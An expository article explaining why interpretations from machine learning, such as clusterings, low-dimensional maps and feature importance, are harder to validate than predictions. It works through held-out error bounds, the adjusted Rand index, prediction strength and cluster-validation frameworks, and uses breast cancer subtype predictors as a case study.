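# Why machine learning interpretations are harder to validate than predictions

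## How predictions are validated, and what an interpretation claims

Machine learning is the fitting of models to data by computer, and people use it for both prediction and discovery. In prediction, a model takes in the pixels of a scanned letter and returns the letter, or takes in a patient's records and returns a risk. For discovery, biologists have used machine learning to sort breast tumours into genomic subtypes, astronomers to find galaxies in sky surveys, and climate scientists to pick out patterns such as El Niño. These examples come from *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (Allen, Gan and Zheng, 2023), a statistical review of techniques that help people understand data, a fitted model or the model's output.

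An insight of this kind is an interpretation, and it becomes a discovery when someone claims it is true beyond the data set it came from. For example, a researcher might find that the tumours in a hospital's freezer fall into five groups, then claim as a discovery that the cancer has five subtypes. Doctors may treat people differently because of that claim, so it matters whether anyone can check it. Every student of the field learns a routine check for predictions. For discoveries, Allen and colleagues report that there are very few widely accepted checks and that most people who use these techniques do no validation.

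### Held-out validation

Testing a model on data it wasn't fitted to is about as old as machine learning. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs built a scanner and collected 1,800 handwritten characters, the 26 capital letters and 10 digits from each of 50 writers. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Woody Bledsoe of Sandia Labs received a copy on punch cards and did what may have been the first train-test split. He fitted his recognition method on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the other 10, where it got about 60% wrong. Using the same split, Chao Kong Chow got an error rate of 41.7%, and a later team at the Stanford Research Institute reached 31.7%. People reading the same characters had an error rate of 15.7%.

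Errors on the 40 training writers would have been poor evidence of how well the program reads new handwriting. A program that stores every training character with its label and looks up the answer makes no mistakes on those characters, but may be useless on the next one. Analysts therefore need held-out data, which they keep out of all fitting and choosing and use only for the final check. Bledsoe held out whole writers, so his figure came from people whose handwriting was not in the training data.

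In symbols, let f be the fitted rule, x the input, y the observed answer and ℓ the loss, a number for how bad it is to say f(x) when the answer is y. For character recognition the loss can be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The quantity of interest is the risk R(f), the average loss over all the cases that the source of the data could produce. The estimate from n held-out cases is

R̂(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

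If the analyst fixed f before looking at these cases, and they come from the same source, each term has the expected value R(f), and so does the average. The estimate is unbiased. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off it can be. For independent cases and a loss between 0 and 1,

P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has a test set of 10,000 images. Setting n = 10,000 and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε ≈ 0.014, so with 95% confidence the measured error rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true one. The margin shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data. *Sequential Nature of Recommender Systems Disrupts the Evaluation Process* (2022) gives a version of the bound for several rules at once, which multiplies the right-hand side by the number of rules. For a thousand rules, all fixed in advance, the margin rises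 from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points.

This calculation doesn't depend on how f works, so f can be a straight line or a neural network with billions of parameters that nobody understands. This generality is a large part of why the method spread so widely. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes scoring on shared predictive tests as the dominant way to evaluate machine learning models.

The formula requires a rule f that applies to any new case, an observed answer y for that case, and a loss ℓ whose meaning people agree on, so that everyone counts a lower loss as a better result.

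### Three kinds of interpretation

Clustering divides observations into groups. Allen and colleagues use a data set of 841 book chapters by four English-language authors, with each chapter reduced to its counts of 69 very common words. To sort the chapters with K-means, the analyst first chooses the number of groups, K. The algorithm places K centres among the data, assigns each chapter to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its chapters, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It outputs a label from 1 to K for each chapter.

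An embedding plots the same chapters, each a point in 69 dimensions, as dots on a flat map. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the points onto the directions in which the data vary most. The newer methods t-SNE and UMAP are instead designed to keep neighbouring points close together. Someone who sees four separate groups of dots on the map may conclude that there are four styles of writing.

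Feature importance is a measure of how much an input variable matters. Another of the review's data sets covers 1,994 communities with 122 variables each, and the task is to predict the rate of violent crime. One way to rank the variables is to shuffle one column at a time, such as housing density, and see how much worse the model's predictions become. Other methods calculate importance from the model's coefficients or from the splits in its decision trees, and the meaning of the number depends on the method.

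Each of these outputs should have a target quantity, the exact thing the interpretation is meant to get right. For the chapters, we know who wrote each one, so we can score a clustering against those names as the ground truth, or right answer. A biologist with unlabelled tumours has no such labels. With the crime data, we can score predictions against the recorded crime rates of held-out communities, but the data don't include the true importance of housing density.

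### Scoring agreement between two groupings

Suppose an analyst has two groupings of the same items and wants to know how similar they are. The group labels are arbitrary, since group 1 in one run may be group 3 in the next, so the analyst can't compare them directly. The usual solution is to check, for each pair of items, whether both groupings put the two items together or both keep them apart. The Rand index is the share of pairs on which the groupings agree.

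Suppose six items are grouped first as {1,2,3},{4,5,6} and then as {1,2},{3,4,5,6}. Of the 15 possible pairs, the first grouping puts 6 together and the second puts 7 together. Four pairs are together in both groupings (1–2, 4–5, 4–6 and 5–6), and six are apart in both (item 1 or 2 with item 4, 5 or 6). The Rand index is the share of pairs on which the groupings agree, (4 + 6)/15 = 0.67.

That sounds respectable until one works out what luck would give. If the items fell at random into groups of these same sizes, the expected number of pairs together in both would be 6 × 7/15 = 2.8, and the Rand index would average 0.51. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) removes this head start:

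ARI = (S − E)/(M − E),

where S is the number of pairs together in both groupings, E is the number expected by chance, and M is the average of the two groupings' totals, here (6 + 7)/2 = 6.5. So the ARI is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) = 1.2/3.7 = 0.32. Identical groupings score 1 and chance agreement scores about 0. Allen and colleagues describe the index as lying between zero and one, but it can fall below zero when two groupings agree less than chance would have them: {1,2},{3,4} against {1,3},{2,4} scores −0.5.

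The ARI measures agreement. It measures accuracy only when one of the two groupings is the ground truth.

### Words for a result that holds up

Several terms sound interchangeable, and different fields have used some of them in opposite senses. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) tried to settle the meanings of two of them. It uses "reproducibility" for work with the original authors' own code and data, which the Association for Computing Machinery at the time called "replicability". The table follows the National Academies' usage for both words.

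| Term | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Do the same data and the same code give the same result? |
| Replicability | Does a new study of the same question, with its own data, give a consistent result? |
| Generalisability | How well does a result found on one sample hold on another? |
| Stability | How little does the result change after slight changes to the data or the analysis choices? |
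| Reliability | Does the result stand up to reasonable tests well enough to build on? |

Reliability is the hardest to define. Allen and colleagues require a reliable finding to hold under small changes in the data or model, predict out of sample, and fit what specialists already know. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025) sets a stricter standard, similarity to the ground truth, but concedes that ground truth for interpretations is rarely observed. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng, in *Reproducibility, Replicability and Reliability*, points out that neither reproducibility nor replicability guarantees reliability, and that reliability does not imply absolute truth.

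The National Academies use an archery target to show that consistent results can be wrong. Three arrows close together in the outer ring are precise but inaccurate. If the bull's-eye is hidden, a spectator sees only that the arrows are close together and cannot conclude that the archer is good. Gan and colleagues therefore treat stability as a prerequisite and a practical proxy for correctness, because an interpretation that changes a great deal under small disturbances is unlikely to be right, though a stable one may still be wrong. They found that popular interpretations were notably less stable than the same models' predictions.

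### The argument that interpretations are harder to validate

Allen and colleagues begin by holding interpretations to the same standard as predictions. They consider an interpretation validated if the discovery generalises well to new, similar data. They then give two reasons why using a training set and a test set is much less straightforward for interpretations than for predictions.

Their first premise is that many techniques make a discovery in the current data but provide no function (the f in the formula) for applying it to new data. Clustering the training chapters, for example, labels only those chapters, not the test chapters. In their account, t-SNE and UMAP likewise give positions only for the points they were run on.

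The other premise is that there is no consensus on how to measure the accuracy of an interpretation. Prediction has well-established error metrics. Most proposals for interpretations rely on the judgement of laypeople or specialists, which does not supply an objective error measure ℓ like the one used for prediction. Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, add that people checking interpretations are prone to bias and to seeing patterns that do not exist.

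The premise about new data is true of many methods, but it is the weaker of the two. K-means produces cluster centres, and an analyst can label any new chapter by the nearest one. PCA produces directions onto which new points can be projected. When a method produces nothing that can be applied to new cases, an analyst can construct an f by training a classifier on the old labels. This adds assumptions, but the gap is technical and there are known ways to fill it.

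Filling it helps the analyst only a little. Suppose the new chapter receives label 3. Checking that label requires an observed y to compare with the prediction f(x), and nobody has observed one. Chang and colleagues state as a separate premise that unsupervised problems, those with no outcome variable, lack a target against which to quantify accuracy. Allen and colleagues do not list this separately. The missing target seems the most basic of the difficulties. It also accounts for part of the disagreement over metrics, because if the correct labels were known, the ARI would score a clustering about as well as an error rate scores a classifier.

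An answer key would solve only part of the problem. In clustering, two analysts with the same key might still disagree about whether it matters more to group the right items together or to find the right number of groups. In feature importance, the problem arises even earlier, because two methods may be estimating different quantities under the same name.

### How a discovery goes wrong

The review also lists reasons why a discovery might fail to validate, some easier to see than others. The model may fit the data poorly, in which case any interpretation of the model also reflects the signal in the data poorly. Or the model may fit the data well while the interpretation fits the model badly. This is a particular danger for methods such as LIME, which explains one prediction of a complicated model by fitting a second, simple model around it. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable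 machine learning*, make the same distinction between predictive accuracy, which is how well the model captures the relationships in the data, and descriptive accuracy, which is how well the interpretation captures what the model learned. Much of the later literature calls the latter faithfulness.

The technique may also answer a different question from the one the scientist asked. Allen and colleagues give the example of the lasso, a form of regression that selects a few variables by setting many coefficients to exactly zero. When several variables are strongly correlated, it tends to select one of them. Imagine two genes, g₁ and g₂, that always rise and fall together, and a disease score equal to g₁ + g₂. The rules 2g₁, 2g₂ and g₁ + g₂ then make identical predictions, so any of them will do for a forecast. But if the computer returns 2g₁, a biologist looking for the genes behind the disease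 will miss g₂. No amount of held-out data from the same source will reveal the omission, because all three rules have the same loss on every case.

Finally, the techniques always return something. K-means with K = 5 finds five clusters even in a featureless cloud of points. Feature selection returns a subset of the variables even if every variable matters a little. A powerful enough method will also find chance patterns in a large data set, so the interpretation overfits the sample much as a prediction rule can. Chang and colleagues connect this to the lack of a null distribution for many unsupervised problems, which would describe the output if there were nothing to find.

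A poor fit between model and data raises the test error, but the other failures don't change it. Clustering and embedding have no test error because they have no outcome to predict.

How often discoveries fail in these ways is unclear. Allen had warned about the problem at a scientific meeting in 2019. When Rice News asked her in *Q&A with Genevera Allen* what share of machine-learning discoveries could not be reproduced, she had no figure and said that anecdotal evidence suggested a problem of unknown extent.

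### Test sets fail as well

Validating predictions also goes wrong in practice, and a fair comparison has to take that into account. One common failure is leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the model, or the model uses variables it should not have, such as a stand-in for the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list at Princeton University had reached 30 fields and 648 papers, including 156 of the 171 papers examined in one review of legal prediction. The list covers only work that someone checked for leakage, so it does not give a rate for science as a whole. Four papers on predicting civil war had reported that complex models outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old method, but the advantage almost disappeared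 after Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage.

Reusing the test cases is another problem. The guarantee above requires f to be independent of them, which stops being true once an analyst looks at the score, adjusts the model and tries again. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, warned that such reuse can easily lead to overfitting to the held-out set. In theory, according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), the error for k models chosen independently of the n test cases is on the order of √(log k/n), while a simple adaptive strategy can produce a bias as large as √(k/n). With a thousand models and 10,000 cases, these are roughly 0.03 and 0.3.

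Repeated testing on the same data has caused less overfitting in practice than theory suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, where entrants could test their models repeatedly on one set of data while a separate set, used once, decided the final ranking. It compared the rankings on the two sets and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, adds that the ranking of models carries over surprisingly well from one image data set to another, but their accuracies do not, even when the data sets are similar.

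The population can also change. Census Bureau employees and high school students wrote the digits in MNIST. Originally, the employees' digits were the training data and the students' digits were the test data, but the creators of MNIST shuffled the two together. A test score on the shuffled set measures how well a model reads that mixture, and gives little indication of how well a model trained only on the employees' digits would read the students'.

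Someone also chooses the loss. In the Adult data set, from the 1994 US census, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* reports that a standard logistic regression is about 85% accurate overall, 91% accurate for Black people and nearly 93% accurate for women. But almost everyone in those two groups in the data earns less than the cutoff, so a rule that always predicted "less" would also score very well on them. Murdoch and colleagues point out more generally that average accuracy is often not enough, since the errors may be concentrated in one class.

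The lasting difference between validating predictions and validating interpretations is that predictions can be checked against observed answers. Agreement on a loss is a matter of degree, and it is possible for interpretations too. A wrong test score is still an estimate of a definite quantity, R(f), and new cases with observed answers will expose the error and provide a corrected score. The civil war papers could be corrected because the wars either had happened or had not. Prediction loses this advantage when there are no more reliable answers to check against, as the Max Planck essay describes for language models that outperform the people who would grade them. Using another model as the judge is a poor substitute because such judges favour models similar to themselves, and for language models this capable, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of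 human-checked answers would.

New data don't provide a correct answer to check a discovery against, only a second discovery to compare with the first. Suppose a laboratory runs its tumour samples through two machines that give slightly different readings, and a clustering splits the samples neatly by machine. Next year's samples go through the same two machines and split the same way. A classifier trained on the first year's labels agrees with the second year's clustering at an ARI close to 1. The groups are stable and the result replicates, but the groups reflect a difference between the machines, not the tumours.

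Researchers can sometimes get around this problem by drawing from the discovery a claim about something people can observe. Chang and colleagues recommend doing this before the analysis begins, for instance by asking how the subgroups of a disease differ in their response to treatment. A trial can then record who recovered, so the claim about treatment can be tested like any other prediction. However, a different division of the same patients might have predicted recovery equally well.

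## Applying a discovered clustering to new data

K-means assigns a new observation to the cluster with the nearest centre, the same rule it used for the original observations. Hierarchical clustering has no such rule. It starts with every observation in its own group, merges the two closest groups, and repeats until one group is left. This produces a tree, or dendrogram, which the analyst cuts at some height to get the desired number of groups. The tree shows which observations merged and in what order, but it contains no centres or boundaries. A hospital could add a new patient and rerun the procedure, but this can change the merges and therefore the labels of patients who have already been treated.

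A clustering can be extended to new data by training a classifier on the old labels, but the classifier's boundaries may differ from the clustering's. An easy way to check is to run the classifier on the original observations and compare the labels. Assigning each observation to the nearest cluster centre reproduces every K-means label, but with clusters from a dendrogram it can change some of the labels used to compute the centres.

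### Clustering the new data as well

To have something to compare the transferred labels with, the standard procedure clusters the new data too:

1. Split the observations at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Cluster the training part.
3. Train a classifier to predict the resulting labels.
4. Use the classifier to predict a label for each observation in the test part.
5. Cluster the test part separately, with the same method and the same number of clusters.
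6. Compare the predicted labels with the fresh ones, usually by the ARI.

Allen and colleagues ran this procedure on the 841 book chapters with K = 4, and on a cancer data set called PANCAN with K = 5. PANCAN has measurements of 13,244 genes for 761 patients with five types of tumour. They clustered both data sets with K-means, trained on 70% of the observations. Their classifier was a random forest, which takes the most common prediction from many decision trees. For the chapters, the predicted and fresh labels overlapped heavily, which Allen and colleagues count as strong validation of the four clusters. The ARI was lower for the tumours, where two of the five clusters were mixed up between the two labellings.

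Neither result depends on the chapters' known authors or the patients' known tumour types. If K-means had split the chapters by subject instead of by author in both parts of the data, the ARI could have been just as high.

A low ARI could also mean either that the two tumour clusters overlap or that the random forest learned the boundary badly from about 530 patients. Overlap is more likely here, because the same two clusters were also poorly separated when Allen and colleagues clustered many random subsamples, which involves no classifier. They also point out that another random split might produce different clusters.

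*Stability-Based Validation of Clustering Solutions* treats this kind of disagreement as a classification risk, with labels from a clustering algorithm in place of true classes. The formula for R̂(f) still applies once the analyst replaces y with the new labels and matches up the cluster numbers. However, any mistake that the algorithm makes in both parts of the data now counts as a success.

### Prediction strength

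Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, proposed a variant that scores a clustering by its worst cluster. They take each cluster found in the test data, list all the pairs of observations in it, and calculate the share of those pairs that the training centres also put together. The prediction strength for k clusters is the lowest of these shares:

ps(k) = min over test clusters j of (pairs in cluster j that the training centres keep together) / (all pairs in cluster j).

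Suppose the six items from the worked example of the ARI have test clusters {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, and the training centres sort them into {1,2} and {3,4,5,6}. The centres keep together one of the three pairs in {1,2,3} and all three pairs in {4,5,6}, so the prediction strength, which is the lowest share, is 1/3. If the two groupings are swapped, the shares are 1 and 3/6, and the prediction strength is 1/2. The ARI is 0.32 either way because it is symmetric.

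With a single cluster, every pair of points is together in both parts of the data, so the prediction strength ps(1) is always 1. Tibshirani and Walther recommend choosing the largest number of clusters k whose prediction strength is above a threshold between 0.8 and 0.9, a range that worked well in their experiments. When there is no separate test sample, they randomly split the data in half several times and average the results.

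They had wanted to estimate the full error of a clustering, which includes both the share of pairs it wrongly joins and the share it wrongly separates. Computing either requires the true groups. When they substituted the test clustering for the true groups in a simulation, the estimate of wrongly separated pairs was reasonable, but the estimate of wrongly joined pairs was poor whenever k was smaller than the true number of groups. For example, if there are three groups and two are close together, K-means with k = 2 will join those two in both halves of the data, and the halves will agree perfectly. Prediction strength therefore measures only the wrongly separated pairs, which is why they recommend taking the largest k that passes.

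Tibshirani and Walther prove that the method works in an idealised case, where the groups are uniform balls of radius 1 with centres at least 4 apart. As the sample grows, the prediction strength of K-means approaches 1 at the true number of groups and a limit of at most 2/3 at any larger number.

In their simulations, with 50 data sets of each kind, how often prediction strength found the right number of clusters depended strongly on the clustering method. For two long, thin clusters, it found the right number 27 times with K-means and 42 times with hierarchical clustering. For four round clusters in ten dimensions, it did so 49 times with K-means and 31 times with hierarchical clustering. When four clusters overlapped heavily in two dimensions, it did so once with K-means and never with hierarchical clustering.

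### What to check, and by which route

Researchers may want to confirm more than whether the same items are grouped together. Ullmann, Hennig and Boulesteix (2021), in *Validation of cluster analysis results on validation data*, reviewed existing practices and organized them in a single framework. The framework first requires researchers to choose the clustering method, the number of clusters and the preprocessing on one data set before opening the other. Ullmann and colleagues found many studies that break this rule. Some use the second data set to pick the method, and others pick the method on all the data and split it afterwards. Both practices make the validation more likely to succeed, much as leakage does in prediction.

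The framework distinguishes two aims of clustering, inferential and descriptive. In inferential clustering, the objects are a sample from a population, such as patients with breast cancer, and new data means new patients. In descriptive clustering, the objects themselves are of interest, as when a biologist groups a fixed set of cancer genes by how they behave across patients. New data then means the same genes measured in other patients, so the genes keep their old labels and no classifier is needed. The premise about new data therefore does not apply to descriptive clustering.

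Researchers can validate inferential clustering on new data in two ways. In method-based validation, they run the same clustering method on the new data and compare the result with the original. In result-based validation, they transfer the original clusters to the new data and check whether the clusters still make sense there. With either approach, they can check internal properties (such as cluster sizes and centres), associations with outside variables, or how the clusters look in a plot. The remaining property, stability of membership, requires both approaches, because checking it means comparing fresh labels with transferred ones. Allen and colleagues followed this procedure.

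The table gives examples that Ullmann and colleagues collected from medicine. Kappa, in the last row, is a score for how well labels agree. Like the ARI, it is corrected for chance, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Property | Method-based | Result-based |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Adolescents grouped by health habits: matched clusters had similar averages in a second sample | Breast cancer patients from other countries: an internal index for the transferred clusters, compared with the index for randomly placed centres |
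| External | Cancer genes: each gene's agreement with known functional categories, correlated across two data sets | Breast cancer patients: similar differences in survival in a second cohort |
| Visual | Patients with pulmonary hypertension: similar plots in a second country | No example found |
| Membership | Spinal pain patients: fresh and transferred labels agreed with a kappa of 0.82 | (the same comparison uses both routes) |

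### How one check can pass while another fails

These checks can give opposite results for the same clustering. Suppose a clustering puts 80% of patients in one group and 20% in the other, and a fresh clustering of a second cohort does the same. The clustering passes a comparison of cluster sizes, but the small group might consist of patients with fast-growing tumours in the first cohort and patients with strong immune responses in the second. If the two traits are unrelated, fresh and transferred labels will agree no better than chance, with an ARI of about 0.

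A clustering can similarly pass a test against survival even when its membership does not replicate. Suppose survival worsens gradually as a gene's activity rises, with no gap anywhere. K-means with K = 2 splits the first cohort into patients with low and high activity, and the same cut separates longer-lived from shorter-lived patients in a second cohort. But if the second cohort varies more in age, clustering it afresh may split it into old and young. The result-based test then confirms that the cut-off is useful, while the method-based test gives no evidence of two natural groups. The reverse happened with the two laboratory machines in the previous section, where membership was almost perfectly stable but the groups would be useless for predicting survival.

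Result-based checks of internal properties are especially easy to pass. In an earlier version of their paper, Ullmann and colleagues warned that transferred clusters resemble the originals by construction. For example, if values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no groups, K-means with K = 2 still places its centres near 0.25 and 0.75. When the two clusters are transferred to a new sample of the same kind, they will again be about equal in size, with averages near 0.25 and 0.75. Ullmann and colleagues suggest comparing the result with what the same steps produce on artificial data without clusters. The breast cancer study with randomly placed centres used a related safeguard.

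None of these checks has an agreed pass mark. Ullmann and colleagues expect slightly worse values on the new data, because the researcher chose a clustering that looked good on the old data. They treat a severe drop as a warning and describe most thresholds for the indices as arbitrary.

### The choice of classifier

The classifier alone can determine the outcome. Suppose 100 points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and another 100 between 2 and 10. Single-linkage clustering, a hierarchical method that merges groups based on the distance between their closest members, separates the two sets at the gap. It separates them again in a new sample of the same kind, so the discovery has replicated perfectly.

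An analyst who assigns each new point to the nearest old cluster centre will get a different impression. The centres are at 0.5 and 6, so the boundary is at 3.25, well inside the long group, and 16 of that group's 100 points are assigned to the short group. The ARI between the predicted and fresh labels is 0.70, and the prediction strength is 0.73, below the recommended threshold. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new point the label of the closest old point, keeps the boundary in the gap between the groups, and both scores are 1.

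Ullmann and colleagues therefore advise using a classifier that matches the clustering method's assignment rule as closely as possible. K-means assigns each point to the nearest centre, so the random forest was not the obvious choice for the chapters and tumours. The original form of prediction strength uses the nearest centre throughout, but the R function described on RDocumentation lets the analyst substitute other classifiers. An analyst who tries several and reports the best agreement is using the test part to choose a classifier as well as for the final check.

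### Breast cancer subtypes

The genomic subtypes of breast cancer went through all of these steps, from a dendrogram to a label for each new patient. Charles Perou and colleagues found them by hierarchical clustering of gene activity in tumours. Their scheme distinguishes luminal, basal-like, HER2 and normal-like tumours. Researchers later divided the luminal group into luminal A and B.

Tibshirani and Walther tried prediction strength on data from 85 patients in this early work. They used a standard algorithm and fewer genes than the original study, and offered the result only as an illustration. With hierarchical clustering in both halves of the data, the prediction strength was 0.53 for two clusters, 0.42 for three and 0.34 for four, so no division came near the threshold. They suspected the clustering method was the cause, because hierarchical clustering builds groups from the bottom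 up, so the large groups in one half may look nothing like those in the other. With K-means, the main split in the tree still reached only 0.59. Some pairs of subtypes scored much higher when tested alone. One luminal group and the normal-like group scored 0.92, but luminal A and normal-like scored 0.59.

Doctors need a label for one patient at a time, so researchers turned the clusters into single-sample predictors. As Sontrop, Reinders and Moerland (2016) describe in *Breast cancer subtype predictors revisited*, researchers cluster tumours on a chosen list of genes, average each gene over the tumours in each subtype, and assign a new tumour to the subtype with the nearest average profile. This method applies nearest-centre transfer to clusters from a dendrogram. The three best-known predictors are Sørlie's, Hu's and PAM50, which uses 50 genes. They differ in their gene lists and training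 tumours but are supposed to recognise the same subtypes.

In 2010 Britta Weigelt and colleagues compared the three predictors on the same tumours and concluded that they did not reliably assign individual patients to subtypes. Across four data sets with 832 tumours, the median kappa was 0.467, which conventionally counts as moderate agreement. Perou and Sørlie, who had helped develop the predictors, replied that Weigelt's team had not centred the data, which means subtracting each gene's average so that measurements from different sources are comparable. When Weigelt's team repeated the analysis with centred data, the median kappa rose to 0.561.

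There was evidence for both sides. Sontrop and colleagues found that, on some types of microarray, the choice of whether to centre the data changed the labels as much as switching to another predictor did. But they also confirmed the low agreement in thousands more tumours. Weigelt and Reis-Filho (2010) report that even when the scheme's own developers classified one cohort of 295 patients by two methods, the kappa between the results was only 0.527.

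The predictors agree much more on some subtypes than on others. Kappa in the published assignments ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 for basal-like tumours, but from 0.19 to 0.63 for luminal B. *Systematic assessment of prognostic gene signatures for breast cancer* compared PAM50 with an older predictor on 947 tumours and found that PAM50 assigned 40.7% of the older predictor's luminal A tumours to luminal B. One type of predictor separates luminal A from luminal B by how fast the tumour cells multiply. If that rate varies continuously, slightly different cut-offs will relabel many patients. This could explain the low agreement on luminal B, but the agreement figures don't prove it.

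Perou's group also argued that some disagreement was to be expected because PAM50 was a deliberate improvement on its predecessors. Sontrop and colleagues tested how closely predictors could agree if they were designed to. From 1,373 tumours in five data sets, they kept only the 812 that five existing or refitted predictors all labelled the same way. They trained new predictors on these tumours, then applied them to complete data sets that had not been used in training. All the data came from one make of microarray and were processed in the same way.

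Nearest-profile predictors now agreed on about 90% of tumours, with a median kappa of 0.865, compared with 71% and 0.575 for the original three on the same collection. Changing the gene list reduced agreement more than changing the training tumours did. But when Sontrop and colleagues compared nearest-profile predictors with another type, which fits a statistical model to a few summary scores, the median kappa was 0.741. The two types labelled almost one tumour in five differently, although they had agreed almost perfectly on the training tumours. Sontrop and colleagues saw this as an obstacle to clinical use, because the label can depend on the type of predictor and it is unclear which type to prefer. If the tumours' true subtypes had been known, they could have measured each type's accuracy and chosen the better one.

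Data processing can affect which subtype a patient receives even when the gene lists stay the same. In 169 Han Chinese patients, *Prediction consistency and clinical presentations of breast cancer molecular subtypes* found that subtypes assigned using Hu's gene list and PAM50's agreed with a kappa of 0.85 after centring the genes, and 0.67 after a different adjustment. Only 69% of the patients received the same subtype from both lists under both adjustments.

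### Survival and new cohorts

Outcomes are observed without using a clustering algorithm, so they provide a check that comparisons between predictors lack. In a 2012 breast cancer study, one of the examples that Ullmann and colleagues discuss, Curtis and colleagues clustered a discovery cohort and transferred the clusters to a second cohort, because doctors would use the subtypes that way. They then modelled survival separately in each cohort and found that the relative risks of the clusters were similar, which is good evidence that the clusters carry information about survival. However, both cohorts came from the same tumour banks, so any peculiarity in how those banks collected tumours could be present in both.

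To be worth measuring, a subtype should also add to what doctors already know. Pathologists routinely stain tumours with antibodies for a few proteins and can define approximate subtypes from the result. *PAM50 gene signatures and breast cancer prognosis* compared these subtypes with PAM50 subtypes in patients from a chemotherapy trial. PAM50 subtype still predicted relapse in a model that also included the staining subtype (P = 0.004), while relapse did not vary significantly by staining subtype (P = 0.31, or 0.12 with three further markers). A physician could reasonably prefer PAM50 on this evidence.

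These results support the claim that patients with different PAM50 labels have different prospects. They do not establish that breast cancer has four or five kinds, or that PAM50 puts the border between luminal A and B in the right place, since a rival predictor with a different border might predict outcomes just as well. This may not matter much to a doctor choosing treatment, who can compare the predictors by their errors on observed relapses. It matters more to a biologist who wants to know what causes each subtype.

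A cohort from elsewhere is a stricter test than a random split, but failure is difficult to interpret. Ullmann and colleagues point out that the clusters may be meaningless or the two cohorts may differ systematically. The possibility of such differences also makes success more informative, because the clusters have been found again in different patients and often in data from a different laboratory.

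A nearest-profile predictor such as PAM50 will sort any set of tumours into subtypes, whether or not they form the same groups, so applying it to a new population does not test whether the clustering holds there. In *Discordance between PAM50 intrinsic subtyping and immunohistochemistry in South African women*, PAM50 sorted tumours from 378 patients into 73 luminal A, 123 luminal B, 89 HER2 and 93 basal-like. To test whether these groups exist in that population, researchers would have to cluster the tumours afresh and compare the two sets of labels, or follow the patients and see whether their outcomes differ by subtype.

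## Judging low-dimensional maps of data

A low-dimensional map gives each tumour a position, rather than the label a clustering would give it. People use the map to judge which tumours are neighbours, how many separate groups there are, how far apart the groups lie, and whether one group blends gradually into another. Each judgement is a claim about a different quantity, and a map can be right about one and wrong about another.

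Maps have one advantage over clusterings, which is that the analyst can check them against the distances between observations in the original data. But this check only shows whether the map represents the data accurately. If two laboratory machines give different readings, as in the earlier example, an accurate map of the samples will show one group per machine.

### Held-out checking with principal components

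PCA is the easy case. Fitting it to training data gives the average observation μ and two perpendicular directions of length 1, v₁ and v₂. A new observation x gets the map coordinates a₁ = v₁·(x − μ) and a₂ = v₂·(x − μ), and the analyst can turn these back into an approximate observation:

x̂ = μ + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂.

Allen and colleagues suggest validating PCA by measuring how far held-out observations lie from their projections, for example by averaging ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the projection of x. The formula for R̂(f) requires a rule for new cases, a loss and an observed answer, and this check has all three. The observed answer is the new observation itself.

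However, the error measures how well the map compresses the data, which may have little to do with what a viewer reads off the map. Suppose two species of beetle have the same range of lengths, with a variance of 100, and differ only in a second measurement, which is −1 in one species and +1 in the other. A one-dimensional PCA map keeps the length and drops the second measurement. It loses only about 1% of the variance, in new beetles as well as the ones used to fit it, so it does very well on the held-out check even though it places the two species on top of each other.

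De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) mapped 3,450 human genotypes with PCA in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*. The first two components explained 5.8% of the variance, and some people who overlapped on the map were well separated on the third component. Held-out reconstruction error doesn't determine how many components to draw, because adding a component never increases it.

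### How t-SNE and UMAP place points

t-SNE starts by turning distances in the data into affinities, which express how likely one point is to be another's neighbour. For points i and j,

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/2σᵢ²),

where the sum covers every point k other than i. The width σᵢ depends on a setting called the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. The algorithm averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and divides by the number of points, which gives one affinity pᵢⱼ per pair. It then calculates a similar quantity from the map positions y:

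qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹,

with the sum over all pairs. Finally it moves all the points around in small steps to reduce the mismatch Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ), which is large when neighbours in the data are far apart on the map. Different starting positions can lead to different final maps.

UMAP works in much the same way. De Bodt and colleagues describe both methods as systems of forces, in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other. Attraction is stronger in UMAP, so its clusters look tighter.

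t-SNE gives positions only for the points it was run on. Adding a new patient changes the affinities and the sum in qᵢⱼ, so rerunning the algorithm can move all the other patients' points.

One remedy is a parametric version, which trains a neural network to assign any observation a position on the map. The network's map may differ from the original method's, and according to de Bodt and colleagues, researchers have only recently begun to study the effects of this change systematically.

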